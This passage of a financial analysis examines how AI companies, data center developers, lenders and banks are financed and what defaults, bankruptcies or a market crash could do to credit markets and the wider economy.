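Tenants of developers such as TeraWulf and Applied Digital usually bring their own chips. Buildings keep their value longer than chips, so a developer's main risks are a tenant that stops paying and a site it can't afford to finish.

TeraWulf and Applied Digital both sold junk bonds in late 2025 that fall due in 2030. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that moved into AI, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent for a campus in New York State. Its tenant there is Fluidstack, a small cloud company, and Google backs part of the rent. Applied Digital borrowed $2.35 billion at 9.25 percent for a campus in North Dakota that it leases to CoreWeave. Google's support probably explains much of the difference in interest rates. TeraWulf's lenders can also turn to Google if Fluidstack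 fails, while Applied Digital's depend heavily on CoreWeave.

AI companies appear to have sold no new junk bonds from late September through early December 2026. For CoreWeave, at least, the obstacle is the interest rate. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in November that the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 "at current yields". Dina reported that CoreWeave was instead planning a loan tied to customer contracts at 7 to 7.5 percent, about half what its junk bonds yielded. If CoreWeave had to replace its $2 billion of 9.25 percent notes at 14.5 percent, it would pay another $105 million a year in interest.

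The closure does little immediate harm to a developer with a finished building, a paying tenant and no debt due until 2030. It is much more dangerous for one that has bought land and ordered transformers but has not yet borrowed the money to build. That developer can seek private credit, ask the tenant to pay for construction or sell the site. MarketWatch reported that Bank of America expects AI borrowing in credit markets to grow by about 31 percent in 2027, with almost all of the increase coming from private credit. EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reports that S&P doesn't expect credit to shut off entirely but thinks weaker borrowers could lose access sooner.

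### A data center in Chapter 11

When a company files for Chapter 11, its lenders can't seize collateral without the court's permission. The existing managers normally stay and keep the machines running. They can ask the court to approve a new loan, ranking ahead of older debts, to pay for wages and electricity. They need permission from the lenders or the court to spend income the company has pledged to those lenders.

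The company then decides which contracts to keep. To keep one, it must make up missed payments and show that it can perform. If it rejects a contract, the other party can claim damages but usually has to wait in line with unsecured creditors. The effect depends on the company's role:

| The bankrupt company is | What it can do | What happens to the other party |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant, such as CoreWeave in a leased building | Reject the lease, normally within 210 days at most | The landlord gets the building back and a limited claim for lost rent |
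| A seller of computing power | Keep profitable contracts and reject others | A rejected customer loses its service and may lose its prepayment |
| A landlord, such as a developer | Reject its duties under the lease | The tenant can stay for the rest of the lease |

Bankruptcy law severely limits the landlord's claim. On a lease with 15 years left at $100 million a year, the landlord could claim only about $225 million of the remaining $1.5 billion, plus unpaid past rent, and might collect only part of that. Bankruptcy therefore shifts much of the burden of a long lease from the failed tenant to its landlord.

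A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) may stay out of its parent's bankruptcy. CoreWeave's lenders could then take over an SPV and own its chips, but the chips would sit in a building that CoreWeave leases and would depend on CoreWeave's staff and software. Moving the chips would take time, and they would earn nothing until they were running again, so the lenders would have good reason to let CoreWeave keep operating while they negotiated.

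Secured lenders can become the owners by exchanging their debt for shares or by bidding the amount they are owed when the court auctions the assets. Few lenders want to run a data center, so they would probably hire an operator or sell to a hyperscaler.

Two earlier cases followed this pattern. Core Scientific, which ran data centers for bitcoin mining, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and kept operating throughout the process, which ended in January 2024. But it switched off about 37,000 machines belonging to one customer, Celsius, after a dispute over unpaid bills. It later rented much of its space to CoreWeave. Cyxtera, which rented out data center space, filed for bankruptcy in June 2023, and Brookfield bought most of the business for $775 million. Both companies restructured while demand for data centers was rising, so buyers and lenders would probably be harder to find in an AI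 bust.

Judging by its second-quarter figures, if falling prices cut CoreWeave's revenue by between about 34 and 59 percent, the company would fail but its chips would still be worth running for a new owner. Running costs, excluding depreciation and share-based pay, were about 41 percent of revenue. If those costs stayed the same, revenue could fall by 59 percent before an owner without debt would lose money by operating. CoreWeave also has to pay interest, so it would run short of cash after a fall of about 34 percent, even before repaying any loans.

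Unfinished sites are more at risk than working ones because they have no income and still need a lot more money. In June CoreWeave had contracts for about 3.7 gigawatts of power, of which 1.5 gigawatts were in use. If it failed, new owners would probably keep most of the 1.5 gigawatts running, but much of the other 2.2 gigawatts might come online years late or never.

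## OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers

Anthropic has enough money to last more than two years even if its sales halved. OpenAI loses over $10 billion a quarter and needs new investors to keep paying its suppliers. Both have promised to buy far more computing power than their current sales could pay for, so if either failed, much of the damage would fall on its suppliers and the companies that guarantee its rent.

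### Revenue, losses and cash

The table covers the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 10 | 17.0 |
| Growth from the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | 10.9 (adjusted) | 0.6 |
| Cash and short-term investments, September 30 | not published | 131.9 |
| Latest share sale | 11, with more to come | 81.3 |

OpenAI is private, so its figures come from what it tells investors. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reported that the $10.9 billion quarterly loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares and does not equal the cash it spent. If OpenAI's cash losses are about as large, the $11 billion it has raised in its current funding round would last about three months. The company has put off listing its shares until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*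 (2026). It depends on private investors until then.

OpenAI's losses are at least shrinking relative to its sales. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. But its projections have been unreliable. In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

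Anthropic's latest revenue figure is about twelve times its revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the small operating loss to two costs: $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than capacity ordered years ahead, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. That charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

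Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year is even less informative about its ability to pay bills. Most of the loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, because the shares had become more valuable. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months and that capital spending took only $0.5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. It then raised another $81.3 billion in its November stock market listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

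Anthropic's lead in revenue is partly due to accounting differences. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

### xAI and SoftBank

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, so its survival depends on its parent. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

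SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, through a subsidiary called SpaceXAI. Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December. SpaceX could therefore lose about $37 billion a year in rent if Anthropic failed or switched to another provider.

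SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, borrows to buy OpenAI shares. It sold its Nvidia stake for $5.8 billion in October 2025, partly to pay for them, and said in February 2026 that its total investment in OpenAI would reach $64.6 billion. In March 2026 it arranged a one-year loan of $40 billion, mainly for that investment. Any part that SoftBank has not refinanced will fall due in March 2027, when repaying it could be difficult if credit markets are still closed to risky borrowers.

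SoftBank aims to keep its net debt below 25 percent of the value of its investments in normal times and 35 percent in an emergency. Suppose a similar company has investments worth 100, including 40 in OpenAI, and net debt of 22. If OpenAI's value halves, the ratio rises from 22 to 27.5 percent. If the other investments also fall by 30 percent, it reaches 35.5 percent. The company would then have to sell assets in a falling market, and could hardly put more money into OpenAI when OpenAI needed it.

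### Which commitments are firm

Anthropic's November 10 filing lists $900.9 billion of purchases and leases that run as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported that about $214 billion of a slightly earlier total depends on conditions or can be canceled. The table shows the largest items, in billions of dollars.

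| Supplier | Amount | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud, to 2033 | at least 121 | Anthropic must pay any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon, to 2036 | at least 110 | The same |
| Microsoft, to 2033 | at least 45 | Firm, except for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Chip leases tied to Broadcom | about 161 | Firm |
| SpaceXAI, to 2029 | up to 120.5 | Either side can cancel during 2027 |
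| Further Google chips, 2028–31 | 125–150 | Depends on delivery, and is not in the $900.9 billion |

The figure for the Broadcom leases comes from a September draft of the prospectus, reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The SpaceXAI contract is the least binding in the total. The initial periods of its two parts end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave by the end of June, having paid at most about $22 billion from December onward instead of $120.5 billion.

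Much less is known about OpenAI's contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts their total at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, and puts Anthropic's total at $671.5 billion. OpenAI's suppliers have disclosed few of the cancellation terms, and some of the amounts are upper limits, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI must pay if it uses less than the contracted amount.

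Even a firm contract may not be worth enforcing against a customer that is running out of money. Suppose a developer owes a supplier 10 a year for five more years, another customer would pay 6 a year for the same chips, and unsecured creditors recover 20 percent in bankruptcy. If the supplier enforces the contract and the developer goes bankrupt, the supplier gets 30 from the new customer and 4 from the bankruptcy, or 34 of the 50 it was owed. It should therefore accept a price cut of up to 32 percent to keep the developer as a customer. In a chip glut, when a new customer would pay only 2 a year, enforcing the contract brings in 18, so the supplier should accept a cut of up to 64 percent.

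Google, Amazon and Microsoft would probably renegotiate with Anthropic, because they own shares in it and can wait for their money. Oracle has as much reason to keep OpenAI in business but can afford fewer concessions, because it owes rent on the buildings OpenAI uses. SpaceXAI might cancel first if it could rent the chips to someone else for more. Lenders with a guarantee have the least reason to compromise, because the guarantor has to pay them anyway.

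### Anthropic's runway

Anthropic publishes enough financial data to apply the runway formula. At the end of September it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit, as Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The November listing raises that to about $228 billion before fees.

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the 12 months from the end of September. It expects a total of $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year.

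The test starts with revenue instead of operating cash flow and subtracts all costs except computing, so that computing bills aren't counted twice. Those other costs were roughly $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge. If revenue halved from its third-quarter level and Anthropic cut none of these costs, it would have about $11 billion a year left for computing. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

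| | Due in first year | Due yearly after that | Runway if payments stay at first-year level | Runway with rising payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts as written | 71 | 117 | 46 months | 31 months |
| Suppliers accept a third less | 47 | 78 | 76 months | 47 months |

The formula alone gives 46 months, but Anthropic's bills would grow, so its money would run out after 31 months, in the spring of 2029. Renegotiation would extend that to the summer of 2030. In both cases Anthropic would outlast a two-year closure of the markets. Oracle and CoreWeave could not count on doing so without stopping construction or winning concessions.

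If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat at the third-quarter level and nothing else went wrong, it would still run out of money in mid-2030. To cover its bills in an average later year without using its savings, it needs about twice its present revenue. Doubling revenue is a modest target for a company that grew 47 percent in a quarter, but its revenue is less certain than its bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that many customers can use less or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, or about 15 percent of what it must pay in the first year.

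Anthropic's suppliers have offered it more money, but some of that could disappear in a bust. Google may provide up to $20 billion by 2030, part of it only if Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon may provide up to $15 billion as it delivers computing capacity. The runway above excludes both amounts.

Broadcom's offer looks more dependable. It will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), which could add almost five months to the 31 months. The notes charge 9 percent a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt. After three years, $10 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $13.1 billion at the lower rate or $14.7 billion at the higher one.

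### The debt behind Anthropic's computing

In November 2025, when its annualized sales were below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion program to build computing capacity in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the program. Separate companies borrowed all of it and are supposed to repay it from Anthropic's payments.

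About $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). An SPV named AI XPV Platform borrows the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It has three classes of debt:

| Class | Amount | Interest | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasury yields | Yes |
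| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders get only the sale proceeds left after the A1 and A2 lenders are paid. The table assumes that the whole $34.5 billion is outstanding and ignores interest and selling costs. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

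| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10, and Broadcom cannot pay | 0 | 20 | 4.5 |

The actual losses would depend on when the default happened. Epoch AI expects lenders to have lent only about $24 billion by the summer of 2027, and the debt shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. A late default would therefore leave less debt, but the chips would be older.

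The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, which leases the sites and pays the project companies that owe the debt.

| Project | Capacity (megawatts) | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | 207 | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | 168 | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | 245 | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
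| Meridian Arc | 430 | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

Fluidstack could hardly pay this rent without Anthropic, so lenders would then rely on Google's support, whose terms differ by site. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's campus in New York State, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. Its support for each building there begins only when that building's lease does, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. If Google's support fell short, lenders to River Bend and Meridian Arc would need a much higher sale price per megawatt than lenders to the other sites to get their money back.

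Google also backs Anthropic's rent on a data center in Kentucky. There, its promise covers Anthropic's own failure to pay, without Fluidstack in between.

If Anthropic stopped paying, most of the first losses would fall on Broadcom and Google. Both would lose a major customer. Broadcom could also be owed up to $42 billion on Anthropic's notes, plus interest, and Google would lose most of the value of its Anthropic shares. Google could at least use the chips and buildings itself, but Broadcom has no large cloud business, so it would have to find another tenant or sell them.

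Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to hold back AI computing in the near term. The deals show that lenders will finance projects far larger than a developer's current revenue. They are weaker evidence that lenders trust developers, because Broadcom supports all but $4.5 billion, or 13 percent, of the chip debt. Epoch AI was also writing in August, before the junk bond market closed to AI companies.

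Outsiders may not foresee all the losses. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but only four in which each company's filings name the other. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus never mentions Akamai.

### Sale, bankruptcy or closure

A larger company would want a failing developer's models, researchers and customers, but not hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts. It would probably buy those assets in bankruptcy court without taking on most of the contracts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the obvious buyers because they have the money and already sell other developers' models, though competition authorities might object. The developer would have to sell quickly, because its researchers could leave for a competitor within weeks.

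Chapter 11 would let the developer reject its computing contracts and keep operating with less capacity. Its existing models might earn enough to pay for that capacity. Kahn reported that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. Most of Anthropic's computing bill was for developing new models, and a bankrupt company could stop that work. Revenue could then fall a long way before the service lost money. But customers move to better models, so this would only give the company time to find a buyer.

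A small developer whose models have close substitutes is more likely to close completely than OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies' creditors would lose money if they shut down a service that covered its running costs. If OpenAI closed, some customers could probably still use its models through Microsoft, which has a license to them until 2032. US bankruptcy law generally lets the holder of such a license keep using the technology.

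### Could customers switch?

Most customers could switch to another developer's models, and their contracts would seldom stop them. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter, while Anthropic's overall revenue growth slowed to 47 percent from more than 140 percent in the quarter before. This suggests that companies compare suppliers and move new spending quickly, though it doesn't show that many left Anthropic, whose revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

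The time it takes to switch to another developer's model depends on what the customer has built. A company that uses a model to summarize documents could probably switch in days. A company whose AI agents write software or handle customers' accounts would have to rewrite instructions and test the agents again, which could take months. Cloud services that offer several developers' models under one contract reduce the legal work, but the customer would still have to do the same testing.

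Switching would be much harder if every customer of a large developer had to do it at once. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest there was little spare computing power in the third quarter. The failed company's data centers would become available, but a competitor would need time to take over the leases and adapt its software to different chips. Until then, prices would rise or some customers would go without. The shortage would be milder if the crash had already reduced demand, and milder still if a court kept the failed company's service running for a few months.

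Government users would need longer to switch models, because agencies must approve a system's security before using it and classified networks have their own requirements. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department, which already used Claude on classified networks, got six months to phase it out. OpenAI agreed at about the same time to supply models for classified work.

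Because the dispute went to court, the six months are better evidence of how long officials expected a switch to take than of how long it actually takes. The department was also replacing a supplier that was still in business. If a developer's service stopped without warning, a military unit with no second approved model could have no model to use for months.

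## How defaults would reach lenders and the economy

An AI company that defaulted would first hurt its own lenders. Funds could then mark down other loans that rely on the same tenants, and suppliers could lose money on shares they own in their customers. Households could also spend less as share prices fell, and companies could build fewer data centers. These cutbacks could cause a recession even if every lender were repaid.

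### Who holds the debt

The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. Lichtenberg reported that such borrowers now account for about 31 percent of the investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The Fed puts outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion, and private credit adds an amount that nobody can measure precisely.

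The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI. This is roughly what they would lose if their borrowers repaid nothing, so it is far larger than any likely loss. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) lists the borrowers as large technology companies, data center developers, special-purpose entities, private credit vehicles and utilities. The total therefore counts a loan to Microsoft the same as a loan for a half-built data center. It probably also includes some lending unrelated to AI, since private credit funds lend to many industries. It leaves out smaller US banks and presumably most lending by foreign banks.

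Much of the riskier debt belongs to junk bond funds, life insurers, private credit funds and business development companies (investment companies that lend mainly to small and mid-sized businesses). Ramzanali points out that these lenders often invest the general public's money, including pensions, life insurance premiums and 401(k) retirement savings.

Some of the lenders are in Europe. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told the European Parliament in November that euro area investors had absorbed the hyperscalers' new bonds smoothly. The sales had only small and temporary effects on similar companies' borrowing, but she expected AI borrowing to grow substantially.

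### Losses on loans and bonds

Banks' losses depend on how much defaulting borrowers owe and how much of it the banks recover. If borrowers owing a fifth of the $1 trillion defaulted and banks recovered half of that money, the banks would lose $100 billion. If borrowers owing two-fifths defaulted and banks recovered only 40 percent, the banks would lose $240 billion.

The largest US banks have somewhat more than $1 trillion of common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first. Their exposure to AI is therefore about as large as their capital, but losses in the harsher example would use up less than a quarter of that capital. 樊 (2026) reported in *美联储重磅报告* that the Fed found banks' regulatory capital close to record highs. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements after more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses.

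That comparison somewhat understates the risk to banks, because the losses in the stress test came from a severe recession that hit all kinds of loans. An AI bust bad enough to cost banks $240 billion would probably cause losses on credit card and commercial property loans too. Banks also still have large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets, and those losses grow when long-term interest rates rise.

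Some banks have lent much more to data centers than others. *This is getting ugly* (Mark, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had spent more than six months trying to sell $38 billion of construction debt for data centers that Oracle leases in Texas and Wisconsin. If the debt sold for 90 cents on the dollar, about what banks were quoting for the debt of Oracle's Jupiter campus, the lenders would together lose $3.8 billion, though JPMorgan alone usually earns several times that in a quarter.

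The effect on new lending could be more serious. A bank that expected to sell its construction loans within weeks, but still has them six months later, can lend less for the next project. Developers could therefore run out of money even if nobody has defaulted.

### Funds that rely on the same tenants

A private credit loan rarely trades, so the fund that owns it has to estimate its value. When another lender sells a similar loan cheaply, the fund's auditors and investors have reason to question the estimate.

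Suppose a fund owns loans worth 100, bought with 50 from investors and 50 borrowed from banks. The banks require that the fund never owe them more than 1.25 times the value of its investors' stake. Half of the fund's loans finance data centers with different developers but the same tenant. The tenant gets into trouble, and the fund marks those loans down by 30 percent.

The fund has lost 15, so its investors' stake is worth 35 and it can owe the banks at most 43.75. It owes them 50, so it must sell at least 6.25 of loans to repay the difference. Few buyers want data center loans now, and other funds exposed to the same tenant are selling too. The fund will probably sell loans it made to other borrowers instead, such as dentists and software companies. Those borrowers may then have to pay more for their next loan, although they have nothing to do with AI. The banks haven't lost anything so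 far, because the fund still had 85 of loans to cover the 50 it owed them.

Investors were already nervous by the autumn. 樊 reported that the prices of business development companies had fallen, that funds were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving than coming in. These limits protect a fund from having to sell everything at once. But an investor who can't withdraw from one fund may sell other assets to raise cash, and the limits may scare off new investors.

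Life insurers are less exposed to sudden withdrawals, because customers often pay a penalty for cashing in a policy early. Their weakness is leverage, the use of borrowed or owed money to own more assets. The Fed found that leverage was historically high at the largest life insurers. An insurer with assets of 100 and capital of 8 would lose one-eighth of its capital if it held 5 in AI loans and they lost a fifth of their value. It could survive that, but might stop buying data center debt for a while. Hedge funds' leverage was also at its highest since the data began in 2013.

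Banks are exposed to AI companies' defaults through their loans to funds. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that a fall in AI asset prices could hurt euro area banks through their strong links to other financial companies, even though the banks have little direct exposure.

### Circular financing

When a strong supplier invests in a customer, outside lenders may lend to that customer too, partly because of the investment. Suppose a chip maker buys new shares worth 10 in a model developer. The developer borrows 20 and spends all 30 on chips that cost 9 to make. A year later the developer fails, and its lenders sell the chips for 30 percent of what it paid.

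| | Chip maker's cash | Lenders' cash |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker buys shares in the developer | −10 | 0 |
| Lenders lend to the developer | 0 | −20 |
| Developer buys chips | +30 | 0 |
| Chip maker pays to produce them | −9 | 0 |
| Lenders sell the used chips | 0 | +9 |
| Total | +11 | −11 |

The chip maker finishes 11 ahead in cash, even though its shares in the developer are worthless, and the lenders lose 11. Without the outside loan, the developer would have spent only 10 on chips and no lenders would have lost money.

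The chip maker's shareholders also lose when its share price falls. Before the failure, the company reported a yearly profit of 21 on these sales. If investors valued its shares at 20 times yearly profit, that added 420 to its stock market value. All of that could disappear when the chip maker stops investing 10 a year, because the lenders would probably stop too and the developer could no longer buy anything.

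A guarantee moves some of the loss back to the chip maker. EconoTimes reported that chip makers sometimes guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as collateral. If the chip maker in the example had guaranteed half the original price, it would pay the lenders 6, leaving them with a loss of only 5 and itself 5 ahead instead of 11. The Fed thinks large technology companies may absorb weaker companies' losses in this way, so they have more at risk than their balance sheets show.

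The ECB warned that circular financing makes underlying demand for AI hard to measure, because a sale funded by the supplier looks like any other sale in the supplier's accounts. Ramzanali adds that suppliers have often lent to customers, but that buying shares in them on this scale appears to be new. The largest AI, cloud and chip companies now own parts of one another, so a problem at one can quickly reduce the value of the others.

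Circular financing is a much weaker criticism when customers outside the circle pay for the final product. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter, presumably most of it from such customers. The hyperscalers are investing about $200 billion a quarter. The two figures don't have to match, because the hyperscalers also sell their own AI products and data centers last for years. But the gap is wide enough that the buildout still depends on investors being willing to wait for returns.

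### Household wealth

Falling share prices could hurt the economy even if no borrower defaulted, because people who feel poorer spend less. Ramzanali cites an estimate by the economist Gita Gopinath, formerly second in command at the International Monetary Fund, that a crash as severe as the one in 2000 could erase more than $20 trillion of American household wealth.

Economists often assume that households eventually cut their yearly spending by two to five cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. A $20 trillion loss would then reduce spending by $400 billion to $1 trillion a year, or about 1 to 3 percent of a roughly $32 trillion economy. A cut at the upper end of that range would be enough to cause a recession.

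This autumn's fall was much smaller. A lasting loss of $5 trillion, roughly the S&P 500's remaining decline after the November 23 rally, would reduce spending by at most $250 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of the economy. The actual reduction would be smaller because foreigners own many of the shares and prices recovered further in December.

Shareholding is concentrated among wealthy people, which makes the effect on consumer spending harder to predict. They tend to cut their spending less for each dollar they lose, but they now account for a larger share of consumer spending. Many people with modest savings would also lose money. Seven large technology companies made up about 35 percent of the US stock market at the end of 2025, so an ordinary index fund is partly a bet on AI. After the crash of 2000, seven in ten 401(k) accounts lost at least a fifth of their value.

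### Construction and equipment

Ramzanali reports that AI-related investment accounted for over 90 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so AI spending would stop contributing to growth if it leveled off, even at a record level, and would reduce growth if it fell.

The five hyperscalers are on course to invest over $800 billion in 2026, about 2.5 percent of the US economy. Halving that investment would directly reduce US output by less than 1.25 percent, because about two-thirds of a data center's cost is computing equipment, much of it made abroad, and canceling an imported chip has little direct effect on American output. If three-quarters of the equipment came from abroad, the direct loss would be about $200 billion, or 0.6 percent. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the rest.

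The 90 percent figure has the same weakness, because it counts imported equipment as investment without subtracting the imports. It is better evidence that other American businesses were investing little than that AI alone kept the economy out of recession.

Job losses would be very uneven. A town with one large construction site could lose most of its building work in a few months, while most places would be affected only through share prices. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs after 2000. A cut in AI spending would also free some workers and materials for other projects, though not immediately. Ramzanali notes that the boom has made electricians harder to hire and delayed other construction.

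Central banks would normally respond by cutting interest rates, but in late 2026 that would be harder because they were raising rates to fight inflation. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that rising public debt is also making governments less able to respond to shocks.

### What central banks are worried about

In September and October 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and other financial firms which shocks could threaten financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them, or 87 percent, named AI. In the spring survey, which the Fed published in May, 10 of 20 contacts, or 50 percent, had named it. The second most common answer in the autumn was a broad fall in risky assets, at 52 percent.

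The survey shows that worry spread quickly, but it is weak evidence of how likely an AI crash is, because it covered only 23 people and each could name several risks. Some who named AI meant AI-driven cyberattacks rather than debt or share prices. According to 樊, respondents expected the worst consequences to come from cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt.

The ECB compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble in its November review. According to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026), the ECB saw a wave of large stock market listings as a possible sign of late-stage exuberance and warned of an abrupt sell-off. It also noted that AI companies' valuations depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts.

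The Bank of England was more concerned with how a shock would spread. It called AI financing "complex, circular and opaque" and judged that stress in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to reach another. Yet it also found that the autumn's market swings had caused only limited spillovers. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* argues that the risks go beyond overpriced shares and may include lasting structural changes to the economy or financial system.

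None of this is a forecast of a banking crisis. The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff had begun modeling several AI scenarios, from a growth boom to a disappointment.

### Which failures would be systemic

A company is systemically important if its failure would seriously damage the financial system or the economy. This is more likely if it owes a great deal, many others depend on its payments, customers can't easily replace it, and its lenders or customers can leave faster than it can raise cash. International banking regulators use size, connections and lack of substitutes, among other measures, to decide which banks must hold extra capital.

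| Group | Size | Connections | Substitutes | Speed of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Very large | Tenants, customers or guarantors for much of the industry | Few at short notice for cloud services | Slow |
| Nvidia | Very large share value, little debt | Guarantees and sales across the industry | Few for new chips, but old ones keep working | Slow |
| Oracle | About $135 billion of debt | Many landlords and project lenders | Few at short notice for its databases | Moderate |
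| Neoclouds and developers | Up to tens of billions each | Often the same lenders and tenants | Other owners could run the sites | Months, or less if a large loan falls due |
| Model developers | Little ordinary debt, huge contracts | Suppliers, landlords and guarantors | Usually available | Customers and staff can leave within weeks |
| Banks, insurers and credit funds | Very large together | Lend to every group above | Slow to replace if many fail | Fast for banks, slower for most of the others |

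The companies whose failure would do the most damage are the least likely to fail. A hospital that keeps its records on Amazon's cloud couldn't move them in a week. But Amazon has ample cash flow, and if it did go bankrupt, the court would have strong reasons to keep the service running.

Oracle comes closest to being both important and fragile. If it lost its investment-grade rating, many funds would have to sell its bonds, and lenders would mark down many data centers that it leases. Even so, Oracle is much less dangerous than Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in September 2008 set off the worst of the financial crisis. Lehman owed more than $600 billion and had to renew much of its borrowing every day. Most of Oracle's debts and leases run for years, so its lenders can't all demand repayment in the same week.

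CoreWeave, with $46.9 billion of debt, is not systemically important on its own. Its lenders would lose money if it defaulted, but they are many times larger than their CoreWeave loans, and new owners would probably keep the working data centers open. OpenAI is also too small to be systemically important if only its debt is counted. Its importance is less clear if its $730.4 billion of computing contracts are included, because Oracle and others have borrowed or signed leases relying on those contracts.

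Looking at one company at a time could therefore miss the main risk. If lenders decided that forecasts of AI demand had been far too optimistic, they could stop lending to dozens of neoclouds and developers at the same time. Each of these companies would be too small to harm the wider economy by failing, but the funds and insurers that lent to all of them might be large enough to do so.

### More like 2000 or 2008?

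When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, shareholders bore most of the losses. The Nasdaq index fell by about 80 percent and took 15 years to return to its peak. US shares overall lost $8.3 trillion. A recession began in March 2001. Many telecom companies defaulted on their bonds, but large banks survived and most other companies could still borrow.

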